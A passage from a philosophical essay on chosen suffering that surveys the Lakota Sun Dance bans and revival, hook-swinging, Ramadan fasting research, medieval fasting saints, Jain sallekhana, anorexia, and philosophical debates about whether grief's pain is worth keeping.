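Price turned the letter into what became known as the Code of Indian Offenses. Under Price and Teller's rules, a first offender lost his government rations for up to ten days. Anyone who danced again lost them for 15 to 30 days or spent up to 30 days in prison. The buffalo were nearly gone and many Lakota depended on those rations, so the government punished people who chose to fast by forcing them to go hungry. Congress never authorised the Code, as the National Indian Law Library's *Civilization Regulations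 and Policy* points out.

Canada came closer to banning the ordeal itself. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act further to amend the Indian Act* set a prison term of two to six months for taking part in any dance that included wounding or mutilation. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Indian Act (1895)* says that Hayter Reed, a senior official in Indian affairs, pushed for this wording, which made the law harder to evade. As written, the law still allowed people to dance if nobody was wounded.

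Even Canada's ban wasn't really a law against suffering, because it covered wounds to "the dead or living body of any human being or animal", and a corpse can't suffer. The same sentence of the Act banned ceremonies at which people gave away money or goods. The ban made no exception for adults who wanted the wounds, and it remained law until 1951.

### Dancing in secret and dancing without piercing

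Reservation agents raided Sun Dance gatherings and harassed holy men, but some Lakota went on dancing in the badlands, where agents were unlikely to see them. Sources disagree about how common this was. Rice (1989) claims that the dance "flourished" in secret and that the bans had little effect on it. The Penn Museum's account says only that some secret dances may have taken place. According to oral tradition, secret dancers kept as close to the original form as they could. If they did, some of them probably went on piercing.

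Other Lakota held parts of the ceremony openly. *The Omaha Dance in Oglala and Sicangu Sioux History* (Thiel, 1990) describes how the parades, mock battles and giveaways became part of the Fourth of July, which fell at about the same time of year. Agents could hardly forbid people to celebrate American independence, although missionaries complained that the Lakota were reviving old habits rather than learning patriotism.

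Some people negotiated for permission to hold a Sun Dance, as Horse Chief Eagle, a Ponca, did in 1912. According to *Using Citizenship to Retain Identity* (2013), he promised to leave out the giveaway, assured the commissioner that the crops were in and invited the local superintendent to watch. The commissioner eventually ran out of objections and agreed. Officials needed reassurance about property and farming.

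The bans also had Native supporters, who likewise worried more about farming and schooling than about pain. Eugene Little, who commanded the police on the Lakota reservation of Rosebud, was upset that children returned to Lakota customs when they came home from boarding school. Lawrence Industrious, of the Standing Rock reservation, was so determined to end the dances that even the government's superintendent found him too militant.

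The ban on dancing ended in 1934, after President Franklin Roosevelt put the reformer John Collier in charge of Indian affairs. Accounts of the Sun Dance's revival differ. According to the Penn Museum, the Lakota revived the dance in public around 1934 without piercing and held it occasionally until about 1958, when they brought piercing back. The New-York Historical Society dates the first public dances to 1951. Gehlsen (2026), in *Pine Ridge chief preserves banned ceremony*, gives an exact date, 16 July 1951, when Chief William Spotted Crow led a dance with federal permission and the dancers prayed for an end to the Korean War. Rice instead points to a 1952 dance led by Frank Fools Crow, which nobody opposed although it was still illegal. MPR's *Sun Dance Ritual* (1974), however, credits Fools Crow with reviving the dance in 1958.

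Some of the dates in these accounts may refer to different events, such as the first public dance, the first with official permission and the first with piercing. Historians also give 1952 as the year officials allowed piercing. Depending on which dates are right, the Lakota danced in public without piercing for between one and 24 years. The law was also unclear. Police arrested a large group at Pine Ridge for holding an illegal Sun Dance in 1971, and Congress didn't protect the ceremony by statute until 1978.

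### Spring Creek, 1969

In July 1969 a volunteer at an education centre on the Rosebud Reservation watched a small Sun Dance in the community of Spring Creek and wrote an account that the Penn Museum published. Residents had persuaded Petaga Wakan, a medicine man from Pine Ridge, to lead it. He danced partly because his son was fighting in Vietnam. His wife and grandniece danced too. The other medicine man, Aopazan, had helped bring piercing back in 1958 and had offered his flesh many times since.

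On the first day the two men cut small pieces of skin from each other's arms, and Aopazan wept and sang as he bled. Early the next morning he had a heart attack while trying to change a tyre. His six-year-old grandson, Canzila, took his place in the dance. Nobody pierced the boy, and Petaga Wakan took on the piercing Aopazan had planned as well as his own.

On the last morning Petaga Wakan sharpened the sticks for his chest, cutting them in a way he said he hoped would cause him great pain. Later a third medicine man, Tahca Huste, pushed the sticks through the right side of his chest and then the left, and tied them to the tree. Petaga Wakan leaned his forehead against the trunk, danced with blood running down his chest, and pulled away until the right side tore. Then he turned and ran outwards until the left side tore too. Afterwards the spectators filed past to shake the dancers' hands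 and thank them.

Petaga Wakan hoped for pain beforehand, but he could still suffer from it because, like Kurtyka on his ledge, he could badly want it to stop while it lasted. He probably had to want that, since a pain he didn't mind would have been a small thing to offer for his son's life. This is the clearest case so far of suffering with constitutive value, because without the suffering he would have made a different offering.

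He also said he could pierce himself at home and not feel as bad as he did at the Sun Dance: "The two are different, quite different." The wound had value for him only in the Sun Dance circle. The ceremony apparently made the pain worse for him, or at least more serious, whereas many kavadi carriers seem to enter a state that dulls it.

### Whether it was the same rite

Nobody seems to have asked the people who danced around 1934 whether they thought something was missing, but some Lakota views come fairly close to an answer. Tahca Huste (John Fire Lame Deer) later told the writer Richard Erdoes that Christians rely on what someone else suffered for them long ago, while the Lakota try to use the pain of their own bodies to help one another. On that view, a dance in which nobody offers their pain leaves out that help. Aopazan helped bring piercing back and then was pierced himself.

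Those who danced without piercing presumably thought it was worth doing, and some may have thought it was enough. The old vow to dance and nothing more gave them good grounds to think so. In 1969 three of the four dancers on the final day weren't pierced, and the account treats them as full participants.

These views are easier to reconcile if we separate the ceremony from the individual vow. A community can hold a real Sun Dance in which few people or none are pierced. But a man who has promised his flesh in return for his son's life can't keep that promise just by dancing. At Spring Creek, Petaga Wakan could be pierced in Aopazan's place, but someone had to make the offering. Under a ban on piercing, the community can still hold its ceremony, but its members can no longer make their most serious promise there.

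### How much of the harm came from losing the pain

The worst harms came from the ban on the whole ceremony, before 1934. It took away prayer, a gathering of thousands of relatives, and the authority of the holy men, and it was part of a larger attempt to end Lakota religion and family life. For some Lakota, the Ghost Dance, a new religious movement that promised the return of the dead and of the buffalo, took the place of the Sun Dance. The government mistook it for a threat, and in 1890 soldiers killed more than 270 Lakota at Wounded Knee. None of this harm came from a shortage of pain. The government could have done nearly as much damage by banning a painless festival, and its ban on giveaways hurt people who were only being generous.

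The years of public dancing without piercing are a better test, because most of the other parts of the ceremony had returned. Some dancers then decided they wanted the pain as well. In 1974 so many people danced that the organisers had to spread the piercing over three days. The news outlet ICT later counted 96 Sun Dances in a single year on Pine Ridge, compared with only one on the early reservation, but this doesn't show that piercing made the dances popular.

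The Lakota didn't restore everything about the Sun Dance, but they brought back the piercing. Holler shows how the holy man Black Elk adapted the dance to reservation life and reinterpreted it to be compatible with Christianity. Aopazan explained the coloured flags at Spring Creek as a promise to accept people of every race as brothers and sisters, which is very different from the war spirit that alarmed Teller. An abolitionist could say that the dancers were taking back what the government had taken from them, and that they would have been just as keen to restore a forbidden drum. This is surely partly true, but people who were willing to change so much could have left out the piercing too.

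Effort justification doesn't explain this well either. MPR gives Fools Crow's age as 80 in 1974, so he was born about a decade after the ban. Unless he had been pierced in secret, he had no suffering of that kind to justify when he revived the dance.

Schiffman reports a complaint among traditionalists that people should dance to see, and that too many now dance to be seen. A young man who gets pierced to impress his friends has chosen his suffering, but he would lose little if someone stopped him. The revival doesn't show that most Lakota thought the milder dance was not enough, because nobody counted those who were happy with it. It shows only that some serious and well-informed people found the substitute inadequate and went back to the ordeal when they could, which a permanent ban would have prevented.

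### Hook-swinging in India

Reformers in British India attacked a similar ordeal as cruel, an objection that an abolitionist would recognise. At certain Hindu festivals, a man let others put iron hooks through the flesh of his back and hoist him on a long beam that carried him round in the air. He often did this to keep a vow to a deity. Geoffrey Oddie's *Popular Religion, Elites and Reform* (1995) describes the campaign against the practice by missionaries, officials and many educated Indians. The government of Bengal prohibited it in 1865. The government of Madras was wary of interfering with religion and mostly relied on persuasion until its magistrates began to act in the 1890s.

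The reformers also doubted that the men were willing. Many swingers were poor and of low caste, and critics said that they were drunk or that richer people paid them to swing. Officials disagreed about how often this was true. Where it was true, the case for stopping the swinging was much stronger than any Teller had offered, since a man who swings because his landlord expects it isn't making an offering of his own. But an objection to pressure and payment gives no reason to stop a sober man who made the vow himself and wants to keep it.

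Some communities kept the festival but tied the swinger on with ropes or cloth, or swung an effigy instead. A man who was tied on still rose above the crowd in honour of his god, and perhaps many villagers were relieved. Not everyone was, since men still swing from hooks at a few festivals in Bengal and southern India.

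## What religious fasting gives and how much suffering it needs

Fasting is a much more common form of chosen hardship than piercing, and usually a milder one. Moon, Barlev and colleagues report in *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Religious Fasting and Well-Being* that about half of the religions in one large historical database prescribe fasting, and that nearly a quarter of the world's people observe the Muslim fast of Ramadan. Fasts range from skipping lunch to deliberately starving to death, so they help show what a ban on intense suffering would prohibit.

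### What a Ramadan fast requires

During Ramadan, the ninth month of the Islamic calendar, healthy adult Muslims don't eat, drink, smoke or have sex between dawn and sunset. Young children, the ill, the elderly, travellers and breastfeeding women are exempt. Families get up for a meal before dawn and share another after sunset, often with friends or at the mosque, and many people then stay for extra prayers. Headaches, tiredness and irritability are common during the day, but serious health problems are rare.

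The simplest reason Muslims give for fasting is that God commanded it. The Qur'an states the purpose in the same verse as the command: *taqwa*, an awareness of God that some translators render as self-restraint. Someone who has refused water all day because God told her to may find it easier to refuse a bribe. Muslims also speak of gratitude for food they normally take for granted, and of learning how hungry people feel, which is one reason they give so much to charity during Ramadan.

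Obedience to God doesn't require hunger, since he could have commanded something else. Self-command requires a temptation to resist, so a person with no appetite couldn't practise it by fasting. Sympathy with the hungry depends most directly on hunger, although someone who knows dinner is coming learns only part of what it is like not to know when she will next eat.

None of these reasons requires agony. The Qur'anic passage that exempts the sick says that God wants ease for believers and not hardship. According to sayings that most Muslims accept as authentic, Muhammad told his followers not to continue a fast through the night, and said that God has no need of a man's hunger if the man keeps lying.

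Because the fast is a duty, it is less freely chosen than a climb. A few countries, including Kuwait and Pakistan, punish people for eating in public during fasting hours. But most Muslims who fast foresee the hunger and accept it.

### A natural experiment with longer fasts

*Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?* (Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2015) uses changes in the length of the Ramadan fast to test what a more demanding fast does to people. The Islamic lunar year is 10 or 11 days shorter than the solar year, so Ramadan moves through all the seasons in about 33 years. When it falls in the northern summer, Turks fast for more hours a day than Bangladeshis, who live closer to the equator, and when it falls in winter they fast for fewer. The gap reaches about 1.4 hours a day, and neither country's economy can affect it.

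The two economists estimated an equation of this form:

growth = β × log(fasting hours) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect covers whatever stays the same about a country, such as its geography, and the year effect covers whatever happens to all countries at once, such as a worldwide recession. The number β then shows whether Turkey does worse than usual in years when its fast is unusually long compared with fasts elsewhere.

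In 29 countries where at least three quarters of people are Muslim, growth in output per worker between 1950 and 2011 was about 1.2 percentage points lower when the daily Ramadan fast was 10 per cent longer (β = −0.127 on the log of fasting hours, p = 0.002). Countries with few Muslims showed no such effect. Ramadan moves through the seasons, so long summer fasts give way to short winter ones and no country falls behind permanently.

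Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott then applied the same method to about 70,000 Muslims in the World Values Survey. A fast 10 per cent longer raised the share who called themselves quite or very happy by 4 or 5 percentage points, and the share who rated their satisfaction with life above 5 out of 10 by 12 to 14 points. Non-Muslims in non-Muslim countries showed no change.

The figure for life satisfaction is hard to believe. An extra hour or so of fasting a day, for one month, would have to make about one Muslim in eight satisfied with their life who wasn't before. The effect would also have to last, because almost all the interviews took place outside Ramadan. Moon and colleagues also point out that the result implies large effects lasting through the following year. The 70,000 answers contain less information than their number suggests, because everyone in a country has the same fasting hours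 in a given year. But the result held when the two economists averaged the answers by country.

Even if the estimates are right, they compare somewhat longer fasts with somewhat shorter ones. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott call it "patently absurd" to extrapolate their estimates to a fast of zero hours, and extrapolating them to starvation would be just as rash.

### Hunger or company

The two economists explain the increase in happiness with a theory by the economist Laurence Iannaccone, not by hunger itself. In his theory, a religious community is like a club whose members benefit from one another's enthusiasm. Stricter rules make free-riders leave, as the hooks of the kavadi are supposed to, so the remaining members have more committed company.

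Some of the evidence fits. When the fast was 10 per cent longer, the share of Muslims active in a religious organisation fell by 4 or 5 percentage points, and the share active in other organisations rose by about 4. Average mosque attendance didn't change, but people whose age, education and other characteristics predicted little commitment went less often, while those predicted to be most committed went more often by comparison. Belief in God, heaven and hell didn't change. Trust in other people fell, perhaps because sports clubs and unions create less trust than mosques do.

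But well-being rose in every group, including the people who were supposedly drifting away. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott suggest that these people may have found groups that suited them better. If so, the fast made them happier by prompting them to leave the mosque.

Another possible explanation is that people chose to work less. Manufacturing wages grew faster after long fasts, while employment seems to have grown more slowly, as one would expect if they did. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2013) put more weight on this explanation in an earlier working paper with the same title, arguing that Ramadan changes how much people care about work compared with religion. Someone who spends more time with her family and less at a factory could well be both poorer and happier.

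The best evidence that company matters more than hunger comes from schools. Hornung, Schwerdt and Strazzeri, in *Religious practice and student performance* (2023), used the same differences in fasting hours to study test results of pupils aged about 15. In Muslim countries, a fast 10 per cent longer raised later scores in maths and science by about 11 per cent of a standard deviation. In eight Western European countries, pupils whose parents came from Muslim countries also gained on their classmates, but only in schools with many other Muslims. A girl who fasts alone is just as hungry as one who fasts with thirty friends, so hunger by itself can't explain the difference. (She may fast less strictly when nobody else is doing it, though.)

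Moon and colleagues tested the well-being result with Google searches from 16 mostly Muslim countries between 2011 and 2025. They counted searches about sadness, stress, apathy, depression and antidepressants as signs of low well-being. These made up a smaller share of all searches during Ramadan than at other times of year. Longer fasts appeared to help more, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.15). Well-being also began to rise two weeks before Ramadan, when nobody had started fasting.

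Moon and colleagues looked at the weeks around Ramadan, not the year after it, so this was not a direct repeat of the 2015 study. Their measure could also mislead, because if millions of people suddenly search for recipes and prayer times, the share of searches about sadness will fall even if nobody feels better. They found no similar benefit from Yom Kippur in Israel or from the monthly fast of Latter-day Saints in Utah, but weekly data can easily miss the effect of a single day.

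Some evidence supports the claim that fasting makes people more merciful. Hunger usually makes people more irritable and more eager to punish, yet Mehmood and colleagues (2023) found that Muslim judges in Pakistan and India acquitted about 10 per cent more defendants for each extra hour of fasting. Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction*, obtained the same main result from the original data and code. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the extra acquittals were fair.

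Most of the benefit of Ramadan therefore seems to come from what people do together, and the hunger helps because everyone shares it and ends it at the same moment. An absolute ban on intense suffering would affect almost none of this. It might stop a labourer from digging all day in extreme heat without water, but many Muslim jurists would also tell him to drink. A lawmaker would have to set the limit by how much a person suffers, since a fast that is easy in an office can be unbearable on a building site.

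### Saints who hardly ate

In *Holy Feast and Holy Fast* (1987), the historian Caroline Walker Bynum studied Christian women of the later Middle Ages who fasted far beyond what their Church required. Catherine of Siena, who died in 1380 at age 33, lived for years on little more than water, herbs and communion bread, and made herself vomit if she swallowed other food. Lidwina of Schiedam, a Dutch woman who never recovered from a skating accident, supposedly ate nothing but communion bread for many years. Their biographers wanted to show they were saints, so the most extreme claims deserve little trust, but some of these women clearly did starve.

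Bynum thinks they fasted partly because women cooked and served food, so it was one of the few things they could refuse or give away without asking a husband or a priest. She doesn't think they did it because they hated their bodies. They also hoped that going hungry would let them share in Christ's suffering on the cross and take on punishment that souls in purgatory would otherwise bear. For them suffering had a value that Muslims don't usually claim for hunger in Ramadan. Lidwina reportedly said she would not recite even one Hail Mary to be cured. An absolute ban on suffering would have taken away what she believed her life was for.

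An abolitionist can reply that Lidwina's pain released no soul from purgatory, so she was tragically mistaken about what her suffering achieved. This objection is strong against any ordeal whose value depends on a belief that may be false. It is much weaker against a climb, because Voytek Kurtyka really was on the mountain.

Catherine is harder to classify. Her confessor, Raymond of Capua, wrote that eating caused her great pain and that she felt better without food. In Brady's terms, she may have suffered more from meals than from hunger. If so, a law against intense suffering would have been a reason not to feed her. She called her condition an infirmity. In a letter to a man who had criticised her fasting, she said she kept asking God to let her eat as other people did. By then, at least, she doesn't seem to have been choosing to fast.

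### The Jain fast to death

Jainism, an Indian religion devoted to non-violence, has a fast that is meant to end in death. In *sallekhana*, also called *santhara*, a person gradually gives up food and then water. The classic texts permit this in extreme old age, incurable illness or famine, when someone can no longer live by her religious vows, and she normally needs a teacher's consent. The name refers to a thinning of the passions as well as of the body. She must not long for death or cling to life, and Jains say this calm distinguishes the practice from suicide.

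In William Dalrymple's *Nine Lives* (2009), Prasannamati Mataji, a Jain nun whose closest friend had died in this way, describes such a death as beautiful and free of distress. A believer has reasons to say so, but there is some independent evidence. Linda Ganzini and colleagues (2003) surveyed hospice nurses in Oregon about dying patients who had stopped eating and drinking in order to die sooner. Most of these patients died within about two weeks. The nurses' median rating of the deaths was 8 on a scale from 0 (very bad) to 9 (very good). These ratings were the nurses' impressions rather than the patients' own reports, and the patients had hospice care.

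If sallekhana is usually that peaceful, a ban on intense suffering would still allow most cases of it, even though, unlike a Ramadan fast, it ends in death. The ban would apply to a Jain who suffered terribly, but she would also have lost the calm that the vow requires.

In August 2015 the High Court of Rajasthan ruled against the practice in *Nikhil Soni v Union of India*. It told the state to treat the fast as suicide, so anyone who helped could be prosecuted. The judges held that the constitutional right to life contains no right to die, and that nobody had shown that the fast was an essential part of Jainism. Jains protested in many cities, and on 31 August the Supreme Court suspended the ruling, which allowed the practice to continue.

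The judges' test of what is essential resembles the substitution question, since they were asking whether Jains could reach their religious goal without this fast. They probably could, because most Jains die in other ways. But a religion can survive without a practice that matters enormously to one old woman. We should worry more about whether the fast is her own idea. Her family may gain prestige from it or be tired of nursing her, and she may find it hard to ask for food after a public vow. A limit on suffering wouldn't protect her from these pressures if she stayed calm.

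### When a fast is an illness

People with anorexia nervosa eat so little that they become dangerously thin, and they are terrified of gaining weight. Many describe this as a choice and a source of discipline, purity or achievement. Jacinta Tan and colleagues (2003) interviewed ten young women with the illness and gave them a standard test of whether a patient can make decisions about treatment. Most did well on the test. They understood the risks and reasoned clearly about them. But some cared more about being thin than about staying alive, and one said she hadn't minded the idea of dying as long as she died thin.

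This is a serious problem for anyone who defends chosen suffering, because these patients often had the clear reasoning and sincere sense of meaning that we would normally look for in a climber or a devotee.

The historian Rudolph Bell argued in *Holy Anorexia* (1985) that Catherine of Siena and many other Italian holy women had a condition similar to anorexia nervosa. Bynum objects that this diagnosis leaves out what fasting meant to them, and Catherine did want to be close to God, not slim. But she could have started fasting for religious reasons and then become ill.

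An American experiment makes this more plausible. In 1944 and 1945, 36 healthy conscientious objectors volunteered to live on about half their usual food for six months, so that the physiologist Ancel Keys could learn how to treat famine victims. They lost about a quarter of their weight. Many became depressed and withdrawn and thought constantly about food, and some began collecting cookbooks. They had volunteered freely and for a generous reason, but starvation changed how they thought. So the longer a severe fast continues, the less we can rely on a person's word that she still wants it.

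It therefore helps to ask whether the person fasting can stop. A Muslim enjoys her dinner at sunset, and her religion excuses her from the fast if she falls ill. Keys's volunteers knew when their semi-starvation would end. Someone with anorexia can rarely stop so easily, and each pound she loses tends to lead to a stricter target. She may look forward to Ramadan because nobody will ask why she isn't eating. The question is less useful for sallekhana, which is meant to end in death, but we can still ask whether the person could accept food without fear or disgrace.

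How much a person suffers is a poor guide to how ill she is. In the first months of anorexia, when treatment has the best chance of working, many people feel proud and in control. The worst distress often comes later, when they try to recover and have to eat several meals a day. A woman who decides to get better accepts that distress for the sake of her health, so her suffering is chosen too. If her distress became intense, an absolute ban would forbid those meals unless someone had first found a way to remove her fear of eating.

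## Whether grief is worth keeping

Unlike a fast, grief begins with an event that the griever almost never chose, someone's death. People do choose attachments that expose them to grief, though. A man of forty who buys a puppy knows that he will probably bury the dog in his fifties, and a woman who marries a much older man can guess that she will outlive him. But while parents know that children sometimes die, few accept that possibility the way a devotee accepts the hooks.

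People can also choose grief after the death, by refusing to let anyone take it away. A widow who would gladly take a pill for toothache might be offended at being offered one for grief, because the offer seems to treat her husband's death as a health problem.

### Two drugs for grief

Suppose Clara's husband, Tom, has died after thirty years of marriage, and a doctor offers her a choice between two hypothetical drugs, one blunt and one precise. The blunt drug would dull her grief, but also her love and her memories, so that a photograph of Tom would move her about as much as one of a former colleague. The precise drug would remove only her suffering. She would love Tom as much as before, remember him as clearly and know exactly what she had lost, but she would no longer be in a state she badly wanted to end.

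She might understandably refuse the blunt drug, since it would take more of Tom from her. If she refuses the precise drug too, she must think either that the suffering is worth keeping or that no drug could remove it and leave the love. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a reason to doubt that a drug could do this. He wrote that a person who cares about something "makes himself vulnerable to losses", a remark that Dan Moller discusses in *Love and Death* (2007). If being liable to suffer over Tom is part of loving him, a drug that removed the liability would remove some of the love. One way to test this is to look at how people react when a husband or wife they loved dies.

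### How grief usually runs

The psychologist George Bonanno and his colleagues (2002) studied 205 older Americans until 18 months after the death of a spouse. Researchers had already interviewed these people while both spouses were alive, which is an unusual advantage in a study of widowhood.

| What happened | Share of the widowed |
|---|---|
| Little distress before or after the death | 46% |
| Distress that faded within 18 months | 11% |
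| Grief that was still severe at 18 months | 16% |
| Depression both before and after | 8% |
| Depression before, improvement after | 10% |

The rest fitted none of these patterns. So nearly half never showed much distress when the researchers asked. Bonanno found little sign that these people were in denial or had been unhappily married, and they took comfort in thinking and talking about their spouses. People with difficult marriages or long-ill spouses were more common among those who felt better after the death.

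Moller cites other research that points the same way. In one study, widowed people had more symptoms of depression than a comparison group only at two months after the death. He adds that surveys probably exaggerate grief, because people expect the bereaved to be devastated and like them better when they show it. Widowed people are more likely to die soon after their loss, but men are also more likely to die soon after their wives go into hospital with a hip injury. Moller therefore suspects that the higher risk comes more from the practical problems of losing a helper than from extreme grief.

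Losing a spouse in old age is only one kind of loss, though. Rogers and colleagues (2008) found that parents who had lost a child were still more depressed than other parents an average of 18 years later. The results also depend on what researchers measure. Infurna and Luthar (2017) found that about two thirds of the widowed Australians they studied stayed satisfied with their lives, but only 8 per cent did well on all five measures. Moller wrote before both studies, and his suggestion that even the death of a child often has small, short-lived effects now looks too optimistic.

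Some grief hardly fades at all. In 2022 the American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder to its diagnostic manual. At least a year after the death, an adult with this disorder still longs for the dead person or thinks about them constantly, and can't live normally. Lundorff and colleagues (2017), using earlier definitions, pooled 14 studies of adults bereaved mostly by natural deaths and estimated that about 10 per cent develop the disorder. For deaths by accident, disaster, suicide or murder, Djelantik and colleagues (2020) put the figure at 49 per cent. Surveys of whole populations tend to give lower rates.

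These findings count against the old belief that people must grieve intensely to recover, and against the idea that anyone who really loved her husband will be miserable for years. But they don't show that people can love without suffering at all. A questionnaire given six months after a death can't measure how someone felt on the night of the death, and most of Bonanno's resilient widows and widowers remembered pangs of yearning in the early months. A ban on intense suffering might therefore spare many widows a few terrible weeks, and would spare a minority years of misery.

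### What Moller regrets about quick recovery

Widows recover faster than expected, which most people would welcome. Moller is also troubled by it, although he rejects the cynical conclusion that the widows never cared. Academics who are denied tenure recover quickly too, and they cared about it a great deal. People make sacrifices for their husbands and wives and worry about their smallest misfortunes, which is good evidence of love. He thinks the widows' recovery shows only that the mind can separate caring about someone from distress at losing them.

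One of his regrets is about how important we are to our spouses. A baseball player is important to his team only if the team would do worse without him, and we like to think we are important to our spouses in the same way. If Clara would be cheerful and remarried within two years of Tom's death, then he mattered to her as a companion and friend, but someone else could fill those roles without much difficulty.

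This might sadden Tom while he is alive, but it is a poor reason for Clara to refuse the precise drug. A man who hopes his wife will be wretched without him, to prove how much he mattered, doesn't love her very well. Many dying people ask their spouses to be happy and marry again. Tom could also go on mattering to Clara without making her miserable, for example if she still tells his jokes and argues with him in her head.

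Moller also regrets that quick recovery makes us partly blind. He thinks emotions help us perceive value, somewhat as eyes help us perceive colour. He points to patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who did badly at gambling games because bad outcomes no longer seemed bad to them, and to psychopaths, who reason normally but don't grasp why their victims matter. A few months after her husband's death, a widow still knows that he is dead but no longer takes in how bad this is. To that extent she is under an illusion about her own life, and we usually think it better not to have illusions, even pleasant ones.

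For readers who don't feel the force of this, Moller imagines the Super-resilient, who would walk through fire for their spouses but shrug when they die and check what is on television. Most of us find them disturbing. He also imagines the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as keenly after half a century as after half an hour, and who think the rest of us are shallow. Nobody wants to be like them either. Moller thinks our own resilience, which lies between these extremes, is a compromise that leaves us something to regret. In the same way, someone who sensibly favours her own children may still regret how little the troubles of strangers move her. Not every middle position is like this, since a brave person doesn't miss anything about being a coward. Moller doesn't claim that we would be better off with less resilience.

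The philosopher Aaron Smuts disagrees with him. In *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, Smuts argues that we are dismayed by the prospect of no longer caring about the people we love, not by the prospect of being blind to how much they mattered. This is an excellent reason to refuse a drug that would dull our love along with our suffering, but it is no reason to refuse one that would remove only the suffering, as long as love can survive without it.

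### Why grief fades when the loss remains

The philosopher Berislav Marušić lost his mother suddenly when she was 55. He expected to feel pain about it for the rest of his life, but within weeks he was living much as he had before. Marušić (2018), in *Do Reasons Expire?*, turns this into a puzzle made up of four claims that each seem true:

1. His grief was a response to a reason.
2. The reason was his mother's death.
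3. Her death has not changed.
4. It isn't wrong for him to grieve less than he did.

If someone believes something because of good evidence, and the evidence stays the same, it would be irrational for the belief to fade. It seems just as irrational for grief to fade, since the loss that is the reason for it doesn't change either.

People often answer that life has to go on, because there are children to look after and jobs to do. Marušić says these are the wrong kind of reason. They show that it would be useful to stop grieving, much as a bribe might make it useful to believe the moon is made of cheese. He grieved because his mother had died, and the inconvenience of grieving doesn't make her death any less of a loss.

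Martha Nussbaum has a better answer, based on the death of her mother. Nussbaum gradually stopped expecting to see her at Thanksgiving or to phone her at the end of a busy day, and her mother became less central to her life. Marušić accepts that this partly explains why grief fades. But his grief disappeared much faster than his love, and when his mother missed the birth of her grandchildren, her absence from his life seemed to be another reason to grieve.

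He thinks the puzzle has no complete solution. In an essay for the magazine Psyche, *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, he says that we see grief in two ways that we can't combine. From the outside, we can see that grief helps people adjust to a death and can reasonably end once they have adjusted. From the inside, grief is about the dead person, and thinking about one's own recovery shifts attention away from that person. He borrows a comparison with subway maps, which are easier to read because they stretch the distances in the city centre, though passengers can't see the stretching on the map. In the same way, it is reasonable for grief to fade even though the griever can't point to a reason.

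The puzzle may be easier than he thinks. Tillman (2025) argues in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time* that grief ought to come and go. On this view, a man who weeps on the anniversary of his mother's death and enjoys his lunch the next day is responding correctly to her death on both days.

Marušić's essays help explain why the offer of a drug might offend Clara. She would be taking it for her own sake, but her grief is about Tom. The same objection applies to natural recovery, which also benefits the survivor and leaves the death as bad as it was. Anyone who thinks Clara may recover naturally in two months has to explain why she shouldn't take a drug to recover in two minutes.

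Perhaps the difference is that during those two months she reaches for the phone to call Tom, remembers that she can't, and slowly learns to live without him. This would explain why the drug seems much worse an hour after his death than a year after it. But in that case Clara needs time and attention, and the precise drug would leave her with both.

### Cholbi on grief and self-knowledge

The philosopher Michael Cholbi considers grief a unique opportunity to grow in self-knowledge, according to Princeton University Press, which published his book on the subject. He says that each of us has a practical identity, roughly our values, our commitments and how we see our past and future. Philosophy Break quotes his view that the more central someone is to this identity, the more reason we have to grieve when they die. This is why people can grieve for a singer they never met. When Tom dies, Clara's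 plans for retirement and half of her habits stop making sense. She has to ask who she is without him, and she may learn what she has cared about all along.

In a talk on what he calls the paradox of grief, Cholbi asks how something that is bad in itself can also contribute to our well-being. He thinks grievers experience the pain as good because it is part of a larger, valuable experience. He doesn't think they secretly enjoy it or merely put up with it for what they learn. He contrasts grievers with Meursault, the hero of Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, who goes to the cinema with a new girlfriend the day after his mother's funeral. Cholbi thinks we should pity Meursault for being unable to grieve.

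Plenty of grief teaches people nothing about themselves. A woman who always knew how much she loved her sister may learn only how much it hurts to lose her. Cholbi allows for this, since he claims only that grief is often good for us. Self-knowledge also seems too small and too self-centred a benefit. If the father of a drowned child said that his grief had been worthwhile because he now understood himself better, we would think that he had missed what mattered. Cholbi could answer that he is explaining why grief can be good for the father, not why the father grieves.

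The precise drug is a more serious problem for him. Clara's plans would still be ruined if she took it, so she would have as much reason as ever to ask who she was without Tom. Pain might stop her from avoiding the question, but it can also lead to avoidance. People with prolonged grief often avoid reminders of the death. Katherine Shear and colleagues (2016) tested a therapy in which patients retell the story of the death and return to places they have avoided. About 83 per cent of patients given the therapy and a placebo improved substantially, compared with 55 per cent of those given only the placebo. Much of this therapy is painful, and patients accept the pain because the therapy helps them to think about the death and suffer less from it.

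### Knowing about a loss without suffering over it

Philosophers call an emotion fitting if it gets its object right. Fear fits a charging bull but not a moth. A fitting emotion can still be harmful, as when a climber's well-founded terror makes her hands shake. So grief could fit Tom's death even if it did Clara no good.

It doesn't follow that Clara has to suffer. If she knew Tom was dead and felt nothing, something would be missing, as it is for a person who can explain a joke without finding it funny. But between feeling nothing and being desperate for relief, there is a deep sadness that people don't want to end. Clara might sit crying over Tom's letters one evening and be annoyed if a friend rang to cheer her up. By Michael Brady's definition this isn't suffering, because she doesn't want it to stop. Patients make a similar distinction between pain and suffering. *Associations of suffering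 with facets of health and well-being among working adults* describes research in which nearly a fifth of emergency patients with severe pain said they were not suffering.

Moller's arguments show that Clara has to feel something to take in what has happened, but not that the feeling has to be so bad that she wants it to stop. If the precise drug left her deeply sad, she could see her loss as clearly as anyone, and an absolute ban on intense suffering would allow that sadness too.

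A defender of grief can reply that this sort of sadness suits the tenth anniversary better than the first night. If Clara has lost what mattered most to her, a feeling she is content to sit with may be too small for the loss. This is plausible, but it is hard to say how much feeling would be enough. If the feeling always had to match the size of the loss, only the Sub-resilient would feel the right amount.

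David Pearce would replace the sadness as well. On his scale, Clara might drop from +95 to +72 for a month after her husband Tom died, but even then she would feel better than anyone alive today has ever felt. It is hard to believe that she has taken in a catastrophe, even if, as Pearce could say, she feels wonderful about her life and only a little less wonderful when she thinks of Tom. His proposal therefore has a drawback that a ban on intense suffering might not have.

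### Brady's argument that virtue needs suffering

Brady thinks that sadness isn't enough and that a good person will sometimes have to suffer. Stonestreet sets out his main argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A virtuous person responds correctly to her circumstances.
2. Some circumstances are bad.
3. Suffering is the correct response to some bad circumstances.
4. So a virtuous person will sometimes suffer.
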